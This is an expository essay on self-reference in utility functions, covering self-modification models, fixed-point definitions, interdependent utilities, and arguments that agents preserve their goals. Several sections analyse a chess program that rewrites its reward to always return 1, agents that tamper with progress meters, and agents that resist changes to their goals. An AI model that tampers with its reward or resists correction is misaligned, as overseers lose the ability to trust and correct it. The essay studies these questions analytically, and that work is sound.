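# Can a utility function evaluate itself? Self-reference and self-evaluation in goal-directed agents

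## What does it mean for a utility function to evaluate itself?

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want and how they ought to choose, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to specify what a machine should try to bring about. In most of this work, the goals stay fixed while the agent looks for ways to reach them. But some agents can also change their goals. A person can try to acquire a taste for something, and a computer program with access to its own code could rewrite the lines that define its goals. Such an agent must judge the change by some standard, and the most readily available one is its current goals. It then appears to be using its utility function to evaluate that same function, and it is not obvious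 what that means.

### Preferences, utilities and expected utilities

The numbers in a utility function usually represent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective comparison, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", which differs from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. A utility function can represent preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two alternatives, the agent prefers one or counts them equal. Transitivity means that an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Somebody who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no utility function, because X's number would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. Completeness is a demanding condition too, since a person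 may be unable to say whether she would rather see the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

When an agent does not know what its action will lead to, it needs a way to combine utilities with probabilities. The standard one is expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

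Here A is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has something to carry, and this outcome has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker either gets wet (utility 0) or stays dry with free hands (utility 10). The expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it.

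If the utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice flips. The advice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not on the unit or the zero point, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each never changes it. A utility of 10 therefore means little on its own. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article warns against equating Alice's 10 with Bob's 10, and compares the mistake to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. The warning applies equally to two utility functions that one agent has at different times.

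A utility function assigns utilities to outcomes, which an agent uses to calculate the expected utility of each action. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a philosopher who thinks a mother helps her son only for her own happiness. When presented with a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher says instead that she acted for the feeling of importance she attached to her decision. The essay replies, in the form of a programmer's error message, that he has treated the expected utility of an action as the utility of an outcome.

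A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. *Terminal vs instrumental* gives the example of someone who enjoys eating chocolate, approves of the enjoyment, and does not derive the preference from any further consequence of eating it. When an agent changes an instrumental goal, it can judge the change by the goal it was meant to serve. A student who switches from law to medicine because medicine will serve her better can judge the switch by what she wanted from a career. An agent that changes a terminal goal has no further goal of that kind to judge the change by.

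### Keeping a goal as one option among others

Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own future policy, beliefs or utility function. A policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) include some crude cases, such as a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, but exclude ordinary learning. A program that adjusts its responses as it learns still follows a single policy, which already specifies how its responses change with experience.

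In their model of goal change, every action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Keeping its current goals means choosing the same function again, and this option has an expected utility like any other.

A utility function does nothing by itself, just as a marking scheme does nothing until an examiner uses it. The agent predicts where each option leads and uses the function to score the predicted outcomes. When one option is to keep the function, the agent scores the outcome of keeping it rather than the function itself, which removes some of the apparent paradox.

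A small example makes this easier to follow. A robot values cups and nothing else. Its utility function gives one mark for every cup it has made by the end of ten days, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1,000, and the robot can make ten cups a day. Before it starts work, it can choose among these options, none of which costs any time:

- keep its present function and make 100 cups;
- switch to a function that gives one mark per plate, and make 100 plates and no cups;
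- switch to a function that gives every outcome full marks, after which it has no reason to make anything and, let us suppose, makes nothing.

The robot that acts after a switch is the *successor* of the robot that chose the switch. A new agent that the first robot builds is also its successor.

### Reference, choice and justification

To ask whether the cup function can evaluate itself is to ask at least three things at once.

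One question is whether the function can refer to itself without contradiction. The cup function doesn't refer to itself, since it only counts cups. But a designer could add ten marks for every outcome in which the robot still has this very function, and its definition would then refer to the function itself. Some definitions of this sort are harmless, but others are contradictory, such as a function that gives every outcome one mark more than it gives that outcome.

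The robot can also use its function to rank keeping that function against replacing it. The function doesn't have to mention itself for this, because each option leads to some number of cups. In Everitt and colleagues' model, utility functions score what the agent does in the world and what it perceives, and ignore every record of self-modification, yet agents can still use them to rank the modifications open to them. Ranking does require a function that covers the outcomes of both options and an agent that can predict those outcomes. Someone whose preferences don't compare pyramids with pandas may have no ranking between a life devoted to archaeology and one devoted to conservation, even though her preferences don't refer to themselves. And an agent whose function refers to itself correctly could still have no idea what rewriting its own code would do.

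The question about justification is whether the function can show that it is the right one to have. Suppose the robot that values cups ranks keeping its function first. An identical robot that values plates instead would run the same calculation and rank keeping the plate function first. Each function scores highest by its own standard, so these scores can't show which of the two a robot should have. The cup function also can't show that it is the wrong one to have, since it would give a switch to plates a zero even if plates were the better thing to make.

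How we understand justification depends partly on what we think utilities measure. Contemporary decision theorists typically take them to measure an agent's preferences. On this view, a high score means that the agent prefers something, but not necessarily that it is worth preferring. The philosopher John Broome instead takes utilities to measure objective betterness. A utility function can then be accurate or inaccurate, but its own output is poor evidence of its accuracy, just as a second reading from the same bathroom scale is poor evidence that the first was right.

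### Two ways to score the same choice

Even the question about choice has no answer until we specify which function scores the options. The table scores the robot's options first by its current function, then by the function it would have after each choice.

| Option | What the robot makes | Marks by the present function | Marks by the function it would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup function | 100 cups | 100 | 100 |
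| Switch to valuing plates | 100 plates | 0 | 100 |
| Switch to full marks for everything | nothing | 0 | 1,000 |

The present function gives keeping the goal the highest score and the two replacements the same lower score. The later functions give the highest score by far to the function that awards full marks for everything, while cups and plates tie. The robot's predictions about the world are the same in both columns.

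The same method applies under uncertainty. Suppose the switch to plates fails 30% of the time, and a failed switch leaves the cup function in place. Under the present function, attempting the switch has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, well below the 100 from keeping the cup function.

The right-hand column looks odd because it rewards idleness, but a worse defect is that it compares marks for cups with marks for plates as if they were on the same scale. If the designer gave two marks per plate, the robot would still make 100 plates, but the entry would be 200. Similarly, a robot that switched to a function giving one mark per cup, plus one mark regardless of what the robot does, would make the same 100 cups but score 101. By the later-function standard, it ought to make that switch even though its behavior would stay the same. This is the same problem as comparing Alice's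 10 with Bob's 10, but within a single machine. The present-function column avoids this problem because one function scores every row. Doubling all its marks would change the entries to 200, 0 and 0 but keep them in the same order.

Engineers could still build an agent that chooses by the right-hand column. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its moves are legal and who has just won. Its utility is the latest reward. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, by sending a command instead of a move. This is equivalent to the cup robot's full-marks option. A program that scores the future by whatever function it will have by then, a design they call hedonistic, has an incentive to send the command. Both functions stay between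 0 and 1, so their scores look comparable, even though a 1 from the new function no longer indicates a won game.

### Disputes that leave out the judge

Two people can disagree about whether the robot should switch to full marks without either being mistaken, because they are describing different machines. Switching loses 100 cups, which is a reason against it if the robot tries to make cups. But the robot would then have 1,000 marks, ten times what it can earn by working, so it should switch if it tries to get a high reading from whichever function it contains.

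*Is it rational to modify one's utility function*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, opens with a question that includes both standards. Does rationality forbid the change because it would lower expected utility under the current function, or recommend it whenever the new function yields more? The questioner offers an intuition for each side. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, yet we regularly think unhappy people should change their psychology and goals to be happier. The second example is weak support for judging the change by the new function, because most unhappy people already want to be happier, and their present preferences may be enough to recommend the change.

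The answers in the thread vary. One respondent gives the usual argument for keeping a goal, which is that a machine that wants only paperclips and adds a goal of making staples will divert time, attention and steel from paperclips. This argument uses the machine's present function to judge the change, since it counts only paperclips. Another respondent answers by definition that if you want to change it, "it's not your actual utility function." By this definition, a cup robot that chose plates had never valued cups alone. The same respondent considers adding a higher function for what one wants to want, but objects that the same question would arise about that function. Someone else suggests that the goals an agent pursues in practice may roughly approximate a true utility function that it does not fully know, in which case new evidence could give it reason to revise them. These answers hardly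 contradict one another, because the first is about a function the agent could replace, the second is about whatever ultimately motivates the agent, and the third is about the agent's working guess at its true function.

*Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this sort of confusion to the term itself and proposes some labels. Terminal functions describe ultimate values, while proximal ones describe preferences over specific actions or states. An agent's initial terminal function may also differ from its later, modified one. The labels help, but we still have to specify which function does the evaluating.

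Some disputes about whether an agent will keep its goals depend on whether the agent evaluates the change at all. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) is a published correspondence about whether a machine with general intelligence would keep the goals its designers gave it. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, argues that such a machine must be adaptive, so the goals it actively pursues keep changing with experience and the initial ones need not remain dominant. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI safety, agrees about instrumental goals. For terminal goals, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for *goal preservation*, an agent's tendency to keep its present terminal goals because keeping them serves those goals. Bostrom's argument is about a choice the agent makes based on its present goals,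 whereas much of what Wang describes is drift that the agent doesn't choose. A cup-making robot could rank keeping its current utility function above every other option, and its learning process could still change its goal to making plates.

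## Can a utility function refer to itself without contradiction?

Suppose the designer of the cup-making robot wants a utility function that also scores which utility function the robot ends up with. The outcomes must then include facts about utility functions, and some of those facts may be about the scoring function itself. Whether this is contradictory depends on how the outcomes include the function.

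### More functions than outcomes

If every outcome specifies the utility function the robot has at the end, some possible functions appear in no outcome, however many outcomes there are. For example, if there are three outcomes and a function gives each of them either 0 or 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions, so at least five appear in no outcome. Adding five more outcomes doesn't help, because eight outcomes allow 256 functions.

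Having infinitely many outcomes doesn't help either, as the mathematician Georg Cantor's 1891 work implies. Given any arrangement that puts one function in each outcome, we can build a new function that gives an outcome 1 if the function in that outcome gives it 0, and gives it 0 otherwise. The new function differs from each function in the arrangement on the outcome that contains that function, so it is not in the arrangement.

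Everitt and colleagues run into this problem with policies. In their model of policy change, every action includes a choice of the policy the agent will follow at the next step. A history records past actions and what the agent perceived, so it contains policies. But a policy is itself a rule that gives an action for every history. If there were |Π| possible policies and the agent could put any of them into an action, there would be at least |Π| histories. A policy could respond to each history in at least two ways, so there would be at least 2^|Π| policies. This is a contradiction, because 2^|Π| is greater than |Π|.

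They fix this by letting the agent choose a name for a policy instead of the policy itself. The names could be strings of 0s and 1s, which an interpreter reads as computer programs. There are more policies than names, so some policies have no name and the agent can't adopt them. This doesn't exclude the best policy, because Everitt and colleagues prove in an appendix that an optimal policy always exists and that we can assume it has a name.

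Their model of goal change avoids the problem because its utility functions ignore every record of self-modification. But this also means that such a function can't give the robot ten extra marks for keeping it.

### How a program can refer to its own code

A function with that ten-mark bonus needs a way to identify itself, and a program's text can serve as its name. But the function then has to contain that text, and a program that stored a complete copy of its own text would seem to need another copy inside the copy, and so on forever.

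The way around this is to store part of the text along with instructions for rebuilding the whole. The same trick works in English:

*Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"*

Anybody who follows this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

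The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result in 1938, now known as Kleene's recursion theorem. Let Q(x, y) be whatever a program computes from a program text x and some other input y. Then there is a program p that, when given y, computes Q(p, y). In other words, anything a program can do with another program's text, some program can do with its own. (What a program can prove about itself is a separate matter, which Löb's theorem, a result about formal proof, restricts.)

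To define the robot's new function, let x be a text and y an outcome, and let Q(x, y) be the number of cups in y, plus ten if the robot in y is still running x at the end. Kleene's theorem gives a function that computes Q with its own text as x, so it adds ten if the robot is still running that same function at the end. The definition isn't viciously circular, because working out the bonus only requires comparing two texts. Keeping the function now scores 110, and switching to plates still scores 0.

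But the bonus depends on the function's text, not on what it computes. Suppose the robot could replace its function with a shorter program that gives each outcome the same score as the original but runs faster, leaving time to make 105 cups. Switching would score 105 and keeping the original would score 110, so the robot would reject a harmless change that produces more cups. Everitt and colleagues give faster computation as an example of a beneficial self-modification, and suspect it would be hard to write a utility function that allows only such changes.

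### When a utility depends on its own value

The bonus refers to the function's text, but a definition can also refer to the function's output. A designer might want the robot to value how well things are going, and so define each outcome's utility as its marks for cups plus half of its total utility. If the cups earn 10 marks, the outcome's utility U must satisfy U = 10 + 0.5U.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program fitting this definition exists, but not that it ever produces an answer. A program that ran itself to find U would start a second run, which would start a third, and none of them would finish. We have to treat the definition as an equation instead. A solution is a fixed point, a value that a rule maps to itself. We can look for one by repeated substitution: we guess that U is 0, work out the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat.

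| Definition | Repeated substitution from 0 | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| U = 10 + 0.5U | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | 20 |
| U = 10 + U | 0, 10, 20, 30, … | none |
| U = 10 − U | 0, 10, 0, 10, … | 5 |
| U = 10 + 2U | 0, 10, 30, 70, … | −10 |
| U = 1 if U is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | none |

The second definition has no solution, because it would make 0 equal to 10. The third has the solution 5, but someone who starts at 0 and keeps reapplying the definition will alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

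The last definition allows only the values 0 and 1, and both lead to a contradiction. If U is 1, it isn't below 0.5, so it should be 0. If U is 0, it is below 0.5, so it should be 1. The definition has no solution because it jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5. The rule U = 1 − U also turns low values into high ones and high values into low ones, but it is continuous and has the solution U = 0.5. In general, a continuous rule that turns every number from 0 to 1 into a number in the same range has at least one solution.

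A stronger condition guarantees exactly one. A rule f is a *contraction* if there is a number k below 1 such that, for any two values a and b,

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ k · |a − b|

This means that applying the rule always brings two values closer together by at least a fixed proportion. There can't be two solutions, because the rule would leave both unchanged instead of bringing them closer. There must be one, because each substitution moves the value at most k times as far as the last, so the steps shrink fast enough for the sequence to settle. For U = 10 + 0.5U, k is 0.5, and each substitution halves the distance to the solution, 20. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. U = 10 − U has a single solution even though its rule keeps any two values the same distance apart.

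Even when a solution exists, it may not do what the designer hoped. Let v be an outcome's marks for cups and w the weight on that outcome's utility, so that U = v + wU. If w isn't 1, the solution is U = v / (1 − w). With w = 0.5, every outcome's marks double, so the robot's satisfaction in its own success doesn't change its choices. With w = 2, the solution is U = −v, and the robot prefers to make as few cups as possible, although the designer meant both parts of the definition to reward making cups.

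Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, objects to making a person's utility depend on itself at all, because "preferences are utilities", so we can't define preferences afterwards in terms of utilities we already have. He illustrates the problem with an altruist and a purely self-interested man. Suppose the outcome is worth 2 to her and 8 to him, leaving aside any concern for each other. If her utility is the average of her own payoff and his utility, it is 5. If it is instead the average of her own *utility* and his, then U = 0.5U + 4, which gives U = 8. Her own payoff no longer affects the result, so her utility would be 8 even if the outcome were a disaster for her. The rule is a contraction, so it does define a utility, but probably not the intended one.

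### Romeo, Juliet and other people's happiness

Economists meet the same kind of equation when people care about each other's happiness. The economist Ted Bergstrom poses it as a puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, in which Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. Let r and j be the marks they get from their own spaghetti, and let a and b be the weights they put on each other's utility:

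R = r + aJ
J = j + bR

Substituting the second line into the first gives R = r + aj + abR. Romeo's utility depends on itself, by way of Juliet's. If ab isn't 1, the solution is

R = (r + aj) / (1 − ab)

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) examines when a system like this gives each person a unique utility function over allocations (who gets what). When it does, we can work out everybody's utility from the spaghetti alone, and the circularity disappears. For example, if both people get 4 marks from their spaghetti and both weights are 0.5, each has a utility of 8.

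A forum discussion, *Taking into account another’s preferences*, arrives at the same equation, with the condition that ab is below 1. The writer is puzzled that b, the weight the other person puts on you, has no effect on what you should choose. Like the robot's satisfaction, b doesn't affect the choice. It appears only in the denominator, so as long as ab stays below 1, changing b multiplies every outcome's utility by the same positive factor.

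For larger groups, Bergstrom uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. A simple condition of this type requires the weights each person puts on everyone else, ignoring signs, to add up to less than 1. In a large group, even mild affection can violate this condition. Suppose ten friends each get 1 mark from dinner and put a weight of 0.1 on each of the other nine. Everyone's utility is then 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If an eleventh friend joins on the same terms, the equation becomes U = 1 + U, which has no solution. With a twelfth, it becomes U = 1 + 1.1U, so everyone's utility is −10.

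Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss several ways in which systems of interdependent utilities go wrong. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, there are two solutions: both have 0 or both have 1. The couple could be happy or unhappy, and their actions don't determine which. If each person's utility is their own payoff plus twice the other's utility, there is only one solution, but Ray and Vohra call it absurd because it implies that Romeo and Juliet would both be better off with less spaghetti. Following David Pearce, they trace what should happen if Romeo's payoff falls by 1. His utility falls by 1, so Juliet's falls by 2, so his falls by another 4, and the decline never stops.

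To exclude these cases, Ray and Vohra require that there be exactly one solution and that very large utilities shrink when we put them back into the rule. A contraction meets both requirements. Bergstrom accepts any solution of the equations, but Jamison requires repeated substitution, starting from the payoffs, to settle on a value. Under his continuity assumption, a value reached this way always solves the equations, but not every solution can be reached. His test rejects the case with a weight of 2. If we applied it to a single agent, it would also reject U = 10 − U, whose solution of 5 seems unobjectionable.

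Which test is better depends on what the equation is for. If it describes two people reacting to each other's moods, a value they would never reach is a poor answer. If a designer is only using it to write down a marking scheme compactly, 5 is as acceptable as any other mark.

### Wanting cups and wanting a high score

In all these equations, the function stays the same and we ask what number it gives. An agent that can change its function raises a further problem. Suppose two robots both start with the cup function. One aims to make cups, which its function values. The other aims to satisfy whatever function it has. The second robot could achieve its aim without making cups by switching to a function that is easier to satisfy, just as a shopper who only wants the basket to match the list could erase the list and buy nothing.

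As long as neither robot can rewrite its function, they behave in exactly the same way, because the only way to satisfy a cup function is to make cups. But once they can rewrite it, the second robot can also succeed by switching to plates or to full marks for everything. For any outcome, there is some function that gives it the highest possible score. The second goal therefore fixes no outcome in the world. It ranks combinations of an outcome and a function, and we could write it as

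S(o, f) = f(o)

where o is the outcome and f is the function the robot has in it. The agents that Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic pursue a goal much like this one.

Such a goal also can't be an agent's only goal. If the robot's only function is to satisfy its own function, then f is S itself, and the definition reduces to U = U, which is true for every number. Some other function has to specify what the robot wants, and this robot can choose one that is easy to satisfy.

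An agent can still cheat in some ways when its utility function refers to something other than its own satisfaction. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess program could alter the chessboard software to give a high reward for games it hasn't won, even if it judges every change by its original function and so keeps that function. This defect has nothing to do with self-reference and arises because the function refers to the reward and not to the win. A cup function that scored the reading on a cup counter would have the same defect.

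### Goals that contain "I"

The word "I" in "whatever function I happen to have" can also be ambiguous. Suppose we install the same code in two robots, with the goal of maximizing the cups that "I" own. If robot A owns 70 cups and robot B owns 30, the code returns 70 when A runs it and 30 when B does. The code alone isn't a utility function, because it doesn't assign a single number to the outcome. Once we specify the robot, it becomes an ordinary utility function, no more paradoxical than "maximize the cups that robot A owns".

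An agent doesn't need a sophisticated idea of itself to have a goal that refers to itself. A program that aims to use more memory than any other program on a computer can identify itself by its entry in the list of running programs, which works like a proper name. It can then compare its memory use with that of the others and claim more if it isn't first.

Copying makes "I" ambiguous again. Suppose robot A builds a duplicate of itself, and each machine makes 100 cups. Under the goal of maximizing the cups that "I" make, this outcome scores 100 if "I" means this particular machine and 200 if it means every machine that runs this code. Replacing the code creates the opposite problem. If robot A switches to valuing plates but still makes a few cups, those cups count under the first reading but not the second. The designer has to choose a reading, and the choice affects which modifications the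 robot will try to make.

Once we specify the robot, "the cups that I own" has a definite meaning, at least until someone copies or rewrites the robot. For "satisfy my function", we also have to specify a time, because the same robot can have different functions at different times. If we choose the present, the goal turns back into making cups.

Self-reference is therefore harmless when the definition gives each outcome exactly one number once we know which agent it belongs to. The ten-mark bonus passes this test, and so does U = 10 + 0.5U, even though it accomplishes nothing. If several numbers fit, or if "I" and "my function" could refer to more than one thing, the definition is ambiguous, and a designer can repair it by specifying which solution, which machines, or which function at what time. Adding information cannot fix U = 10 + U, or a definition that needs a separate outcome for every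 possible function on outcomes. Those definitions are impossible, so the designer has to use a different one, such as one that puts a smaller weight on the function's own value or uses names in place of the functions themselves.

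## When does a utility function favour its own preservation, and when its own replacement?

The cup robot ranked keeping its function first because either replacement would have meant no cups. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems, whatever their goals, will likewise protect their utility functions from modification, although a few exceptional ones will want to modify them. Omohundro called such tendencies drives because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

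The word "drive" can mislead. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though most of them have good reason to do it. He prefers to speak of reasons. An agent has a reason to keep its final goals, which he calls *goal-content integrity*, because it is more likely to pursue its present goals in the future if it still has them. A robot could follow this reasoning without feeling any attachment to its goals.

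### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

The best-known illustration is Gandhi's refusal of a pill that would make him want to kill people. In the version given in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, he knows what the pill does and expects that he would go on to murder people, which he now regards as bad. We can break his reasoning into five premises:

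1. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to its present function.
2. That function gives weight to what happens after the change.
3. The agent can foresee, at least roughly, how it would act with each function.
4. A successor with a different function would bring about less of what the present function values.
5. The change has no other benefit large enough to make up for that loss.

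If all five hold, keeping the function has the higher expected utility, so the agent keeps it.

Most of the fourth premise follows from what a utility function does. Let a_U be the action that a successor with the present function U would choose, and let a_f be the action that a successor with some other function f would choose. If both successors would choose from the same menu and make the same predictions, then

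EU(a_U) ≥ EU(a_f)

where EU is expected utility under U. The action a_U is by definition the one on the menu with the highest expected utility under U, and a_f is somewhere on the same menu, so it can't do better. Theorems about self-modifying agents extend this reasoning to long series of choices.

The two sides are equal if both successors would choose equally good actions. The cup robot therefore has no reason to reject a function that gives two marks per cup, since a successor with that function would make the same 100 cups. By this argument, the robot has reason to protect what its successors do, and to protect its code only as far as the code affects their actions.

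Partial changes usually fail the test too. For example, a machine that makes paperclips would make fewer of them if it were also given the goal of making staples. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, gives the similar example of a chess robot that resists an added goal of playing checkers.

The robot's survival can matter less than the preservation of its goal. Suppose it must choose between staying switched on with the plate function and being destroyed after handing its workshop to an exact copy that values cups. The cup function assigns 0 to the first option and 100 to the second. Bostrom makes the same point about software agents in general, which can switch bodies or duplicate themselves. He suggests that survival may seem more fundamental to humans than keeping our goals because survival is usually one of those goals.

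### When the premises fail

An agent that doesn't care about the future has no reason to protect its future goals. Suppose a switch from cups to plates would take effect after the fifth day. A robot that counts cups over all ten days would lose 50 of them, so it would refuse. A robot that counts only the cups from the first five days would get 50 either way, so it would be indifferent and might accept the switch in exchange for one extra cup on the first day.

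An agent also has to understand what the change would do. Gandhi would swallow the pill if he thought it was a vitamin. A program that plans well within a game may have no model of the file that contains its goals, or of how editing that file would change its play. Arbital uses the term "big-picture understanding" for an agent's grasp of how its code relates to consequences in the real world.

According to the same entry, an agent will want stable preferences if it has big-picture understanding and is consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their expected results. Keeping its preferences stable also requires either skill at self-modification or enough caution to leave its own code alone. An agent might wish for a way to improve itself that would preserve its goals, but not know of one.

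An agent that wants to preserve its goal may still risk losing it. Suppose an upgrade would let the cup robot make 150 cups instead of 100, but has a probability p of scrambling its utility function so that it makes none. The upgrade has an expected utility of 150 × (1 − p), which is more than 100 whenever p is below one third, so a robot that cares only about making cups would accept a 30% chance of losing that goal.

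The premise about the present function excludes the hedonistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe, which score the future by whatever function they will have then. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest classifying some of these machines differently. If a machine seems to pursue some goal but tampers with the internal meter that records its progress, they think it was trying to raise the number on the meter all along, and gave up the apparent goal when it found an easier way. This keeps the premise intact, but it means we can't always tell which function to apply the argument to until the machine has a chance to tamper with the meter.

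In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality demands goal preservation.

### Opposite goals give the same answer

None of the five premises specifies the goal. A murderer who valued killing above everything else would refuse a pill that made him peaceful, and each step of his reasoning would match Gandhi's. Arbital's second example, a paperclip maximizer, always does whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it would keep its goal for the same reason.

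As with the cup and plate robots, even an outside observer can't tell good goals from bad ones by whether they pass the test. Suppose an inspector thinks a robot is equally likely to have a harmless utility function or a dangerous one, and then learns that it would resist any change to its goals. If both kinds of robot would resist equally, she should still think the two equally likely. She now knows that a dangerous robot would be hard to correct, which is useful, but she doesn't know whether she has one.

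### How often would a random goal preserve itself?

If the argument applies to goals of any content, we can ask how often it succeeds for a goal picked at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and keeping their goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia and assumes we know nothing about what she wants, so he treats the value she places on each possible outcome as a random number. These numbers are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it.

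On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a one-off decision. The same isn't true of keeping and changing her desires, because that choice comes before other choices.

Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, a and b. Before that, she can either keep her present desires or adopt new ones that would make her choose a. Suppose also that she cares only about which prize she gets, and is equally likely to prefer either one. She has no reason to change her desires in either case. If she prefers a, she gets it either way and is indifferent to the change, and if she prefers b, she wants to keep her present desires.

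Sia might also care about whether her desires change, so Gallow counts "keep and get a" and "change and get a" as separate outcomes with separate values. Changing her desires leads to one outcome for certain, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two, so he concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If all the values come from the same continuous distribution, we can calculate the exact probability. Each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require keeping her desires, so she keeps them with probability 2/3. If she had ten prizes to choose from instead of two, the probability would be 10/11.

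These odds assume that Sia has only one possible replacement. If she could choose among three, each leading to its own outcome, the case with two prizes would have five outcomes to compare. She would keep her desires with probability 2/5 and adopt each replacement with probability 1/5. Keeping her desires would still be more likely than adopting any particular replacement, but the total probability of a change would be 3/5. This reversal depends on the assumption that Sia can care about her own desires as much as about anything else. If she cared only about prizes, no number of replacements would give her a reason to switch.

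Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of means that most agents would pursue, and he finds no similar bias toward survival or resources. But he assigns probabilities only to the desires of Sia, his hypothetical agent, and not to the decisions she might face, so he can say only that preservation is more likely than change in "a great many decisions". He also assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are random, though he thinks it fair to object that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want to perform that task.

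A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to its use of his result about pairs of options. The reader argued that two complete plans could be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all of the best plans began with the same step, such as improving one's technology. This objection counts against Gallow's doubts about technology and resources, but it doesn't affect his result about desires, because that result already compares first steps.

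Gallow's paper also contains a case in which the usual advice to preserve one's goal fails, because the action that best serves the goal also replaces it. Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes her goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. If she presses the left button now, she will alternate between the buttons, and after ten presses she will have pressed the left one five times. If she protects her goal by avoiding the left button, she will have pressed it zero times.

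### Goals that are better served by dropping them

The philosopher Derek Parfit studied goals and theories with this property. A theory is indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives her makes her achieve them less well (Chappell 2021, *Parfit's Ethics*). One example is the paradox of hedonism, according to which people tend to become happier by aiming at something other than happiness. An egoist who cares nothing for others misses the happiness that love and friendship can bring. We can call a goal or theory *self-effacing* if the best remedy is to stop holding it.

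Parfit was especially interested in cases where the trouble comes from other people's reactions. In one, an egoist stranded in a desert would gladly promise a driver a reward for rescuing him. But everyone's dispositions are visible, so the driver can see that he will have no reason to pay once he is safe, and she leaves him there. If he took a pill that made him always keep his promises, she would rescue him. If rescue is worth 1,000 to him and the reward costs 100, taking the pill is worth 900 and remaining an egoist is worth 0.

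He would do better by 100 if he could get the rescue and then refuse to pay, but he doesn't have that option. The inequality for goal preservation compared two successors with the same options. The hitchhiker's options depend on his utility function, because the driver examines it before deciding whether to rescue him. As an egoist, he would have worse options, even though he would choose the best of them.

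Threats can have the same effect. Suppose a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens a safe. The threat works because the man cares about his children and responds sensibly to danger. Parfit argues that it would be rational for the man to take a pill that made him temporarily irrational, because there is no point in threatening someone who won't respond. The man may do things that are foolish by his ordinary standards until the pill wears off, but he accepts that risk because the pill removes the robber's reason to threaten him.

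Chappell gives a more extreme example. An evil demon will torture everyone forever unless you come to desire, for its own sake, that other people suffer. A kind person would accept the malicious desire to prevent the torture. But suppose the demon will also carry out its threat if you ever lose the desire. Your malicious self would then want to lose it so that the torture happens. Each set of desires gives you a reason to replace it with the other, much like Sia's two buttons, and the torture is prevented only if the malicious self can't change back. A self-effacing goal is therefore served only by a successor that behaves usefully and can't undo the change.

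Chappell argues that self-effacement doesn't show that something is wrong with a goal, at least for moral theories. Any sane moral theory requires us to avoid disaster when the stakes are high, and a demon could arrange things so that we can avoid disaster only by abandoning the theory. Every sane theory, including whichever one is correct, could therefore be self-effacing in some situation. A moral theory's correctness doesn't depend on which situation we are in, so discovering that we face the demon gives us no evidence against it.

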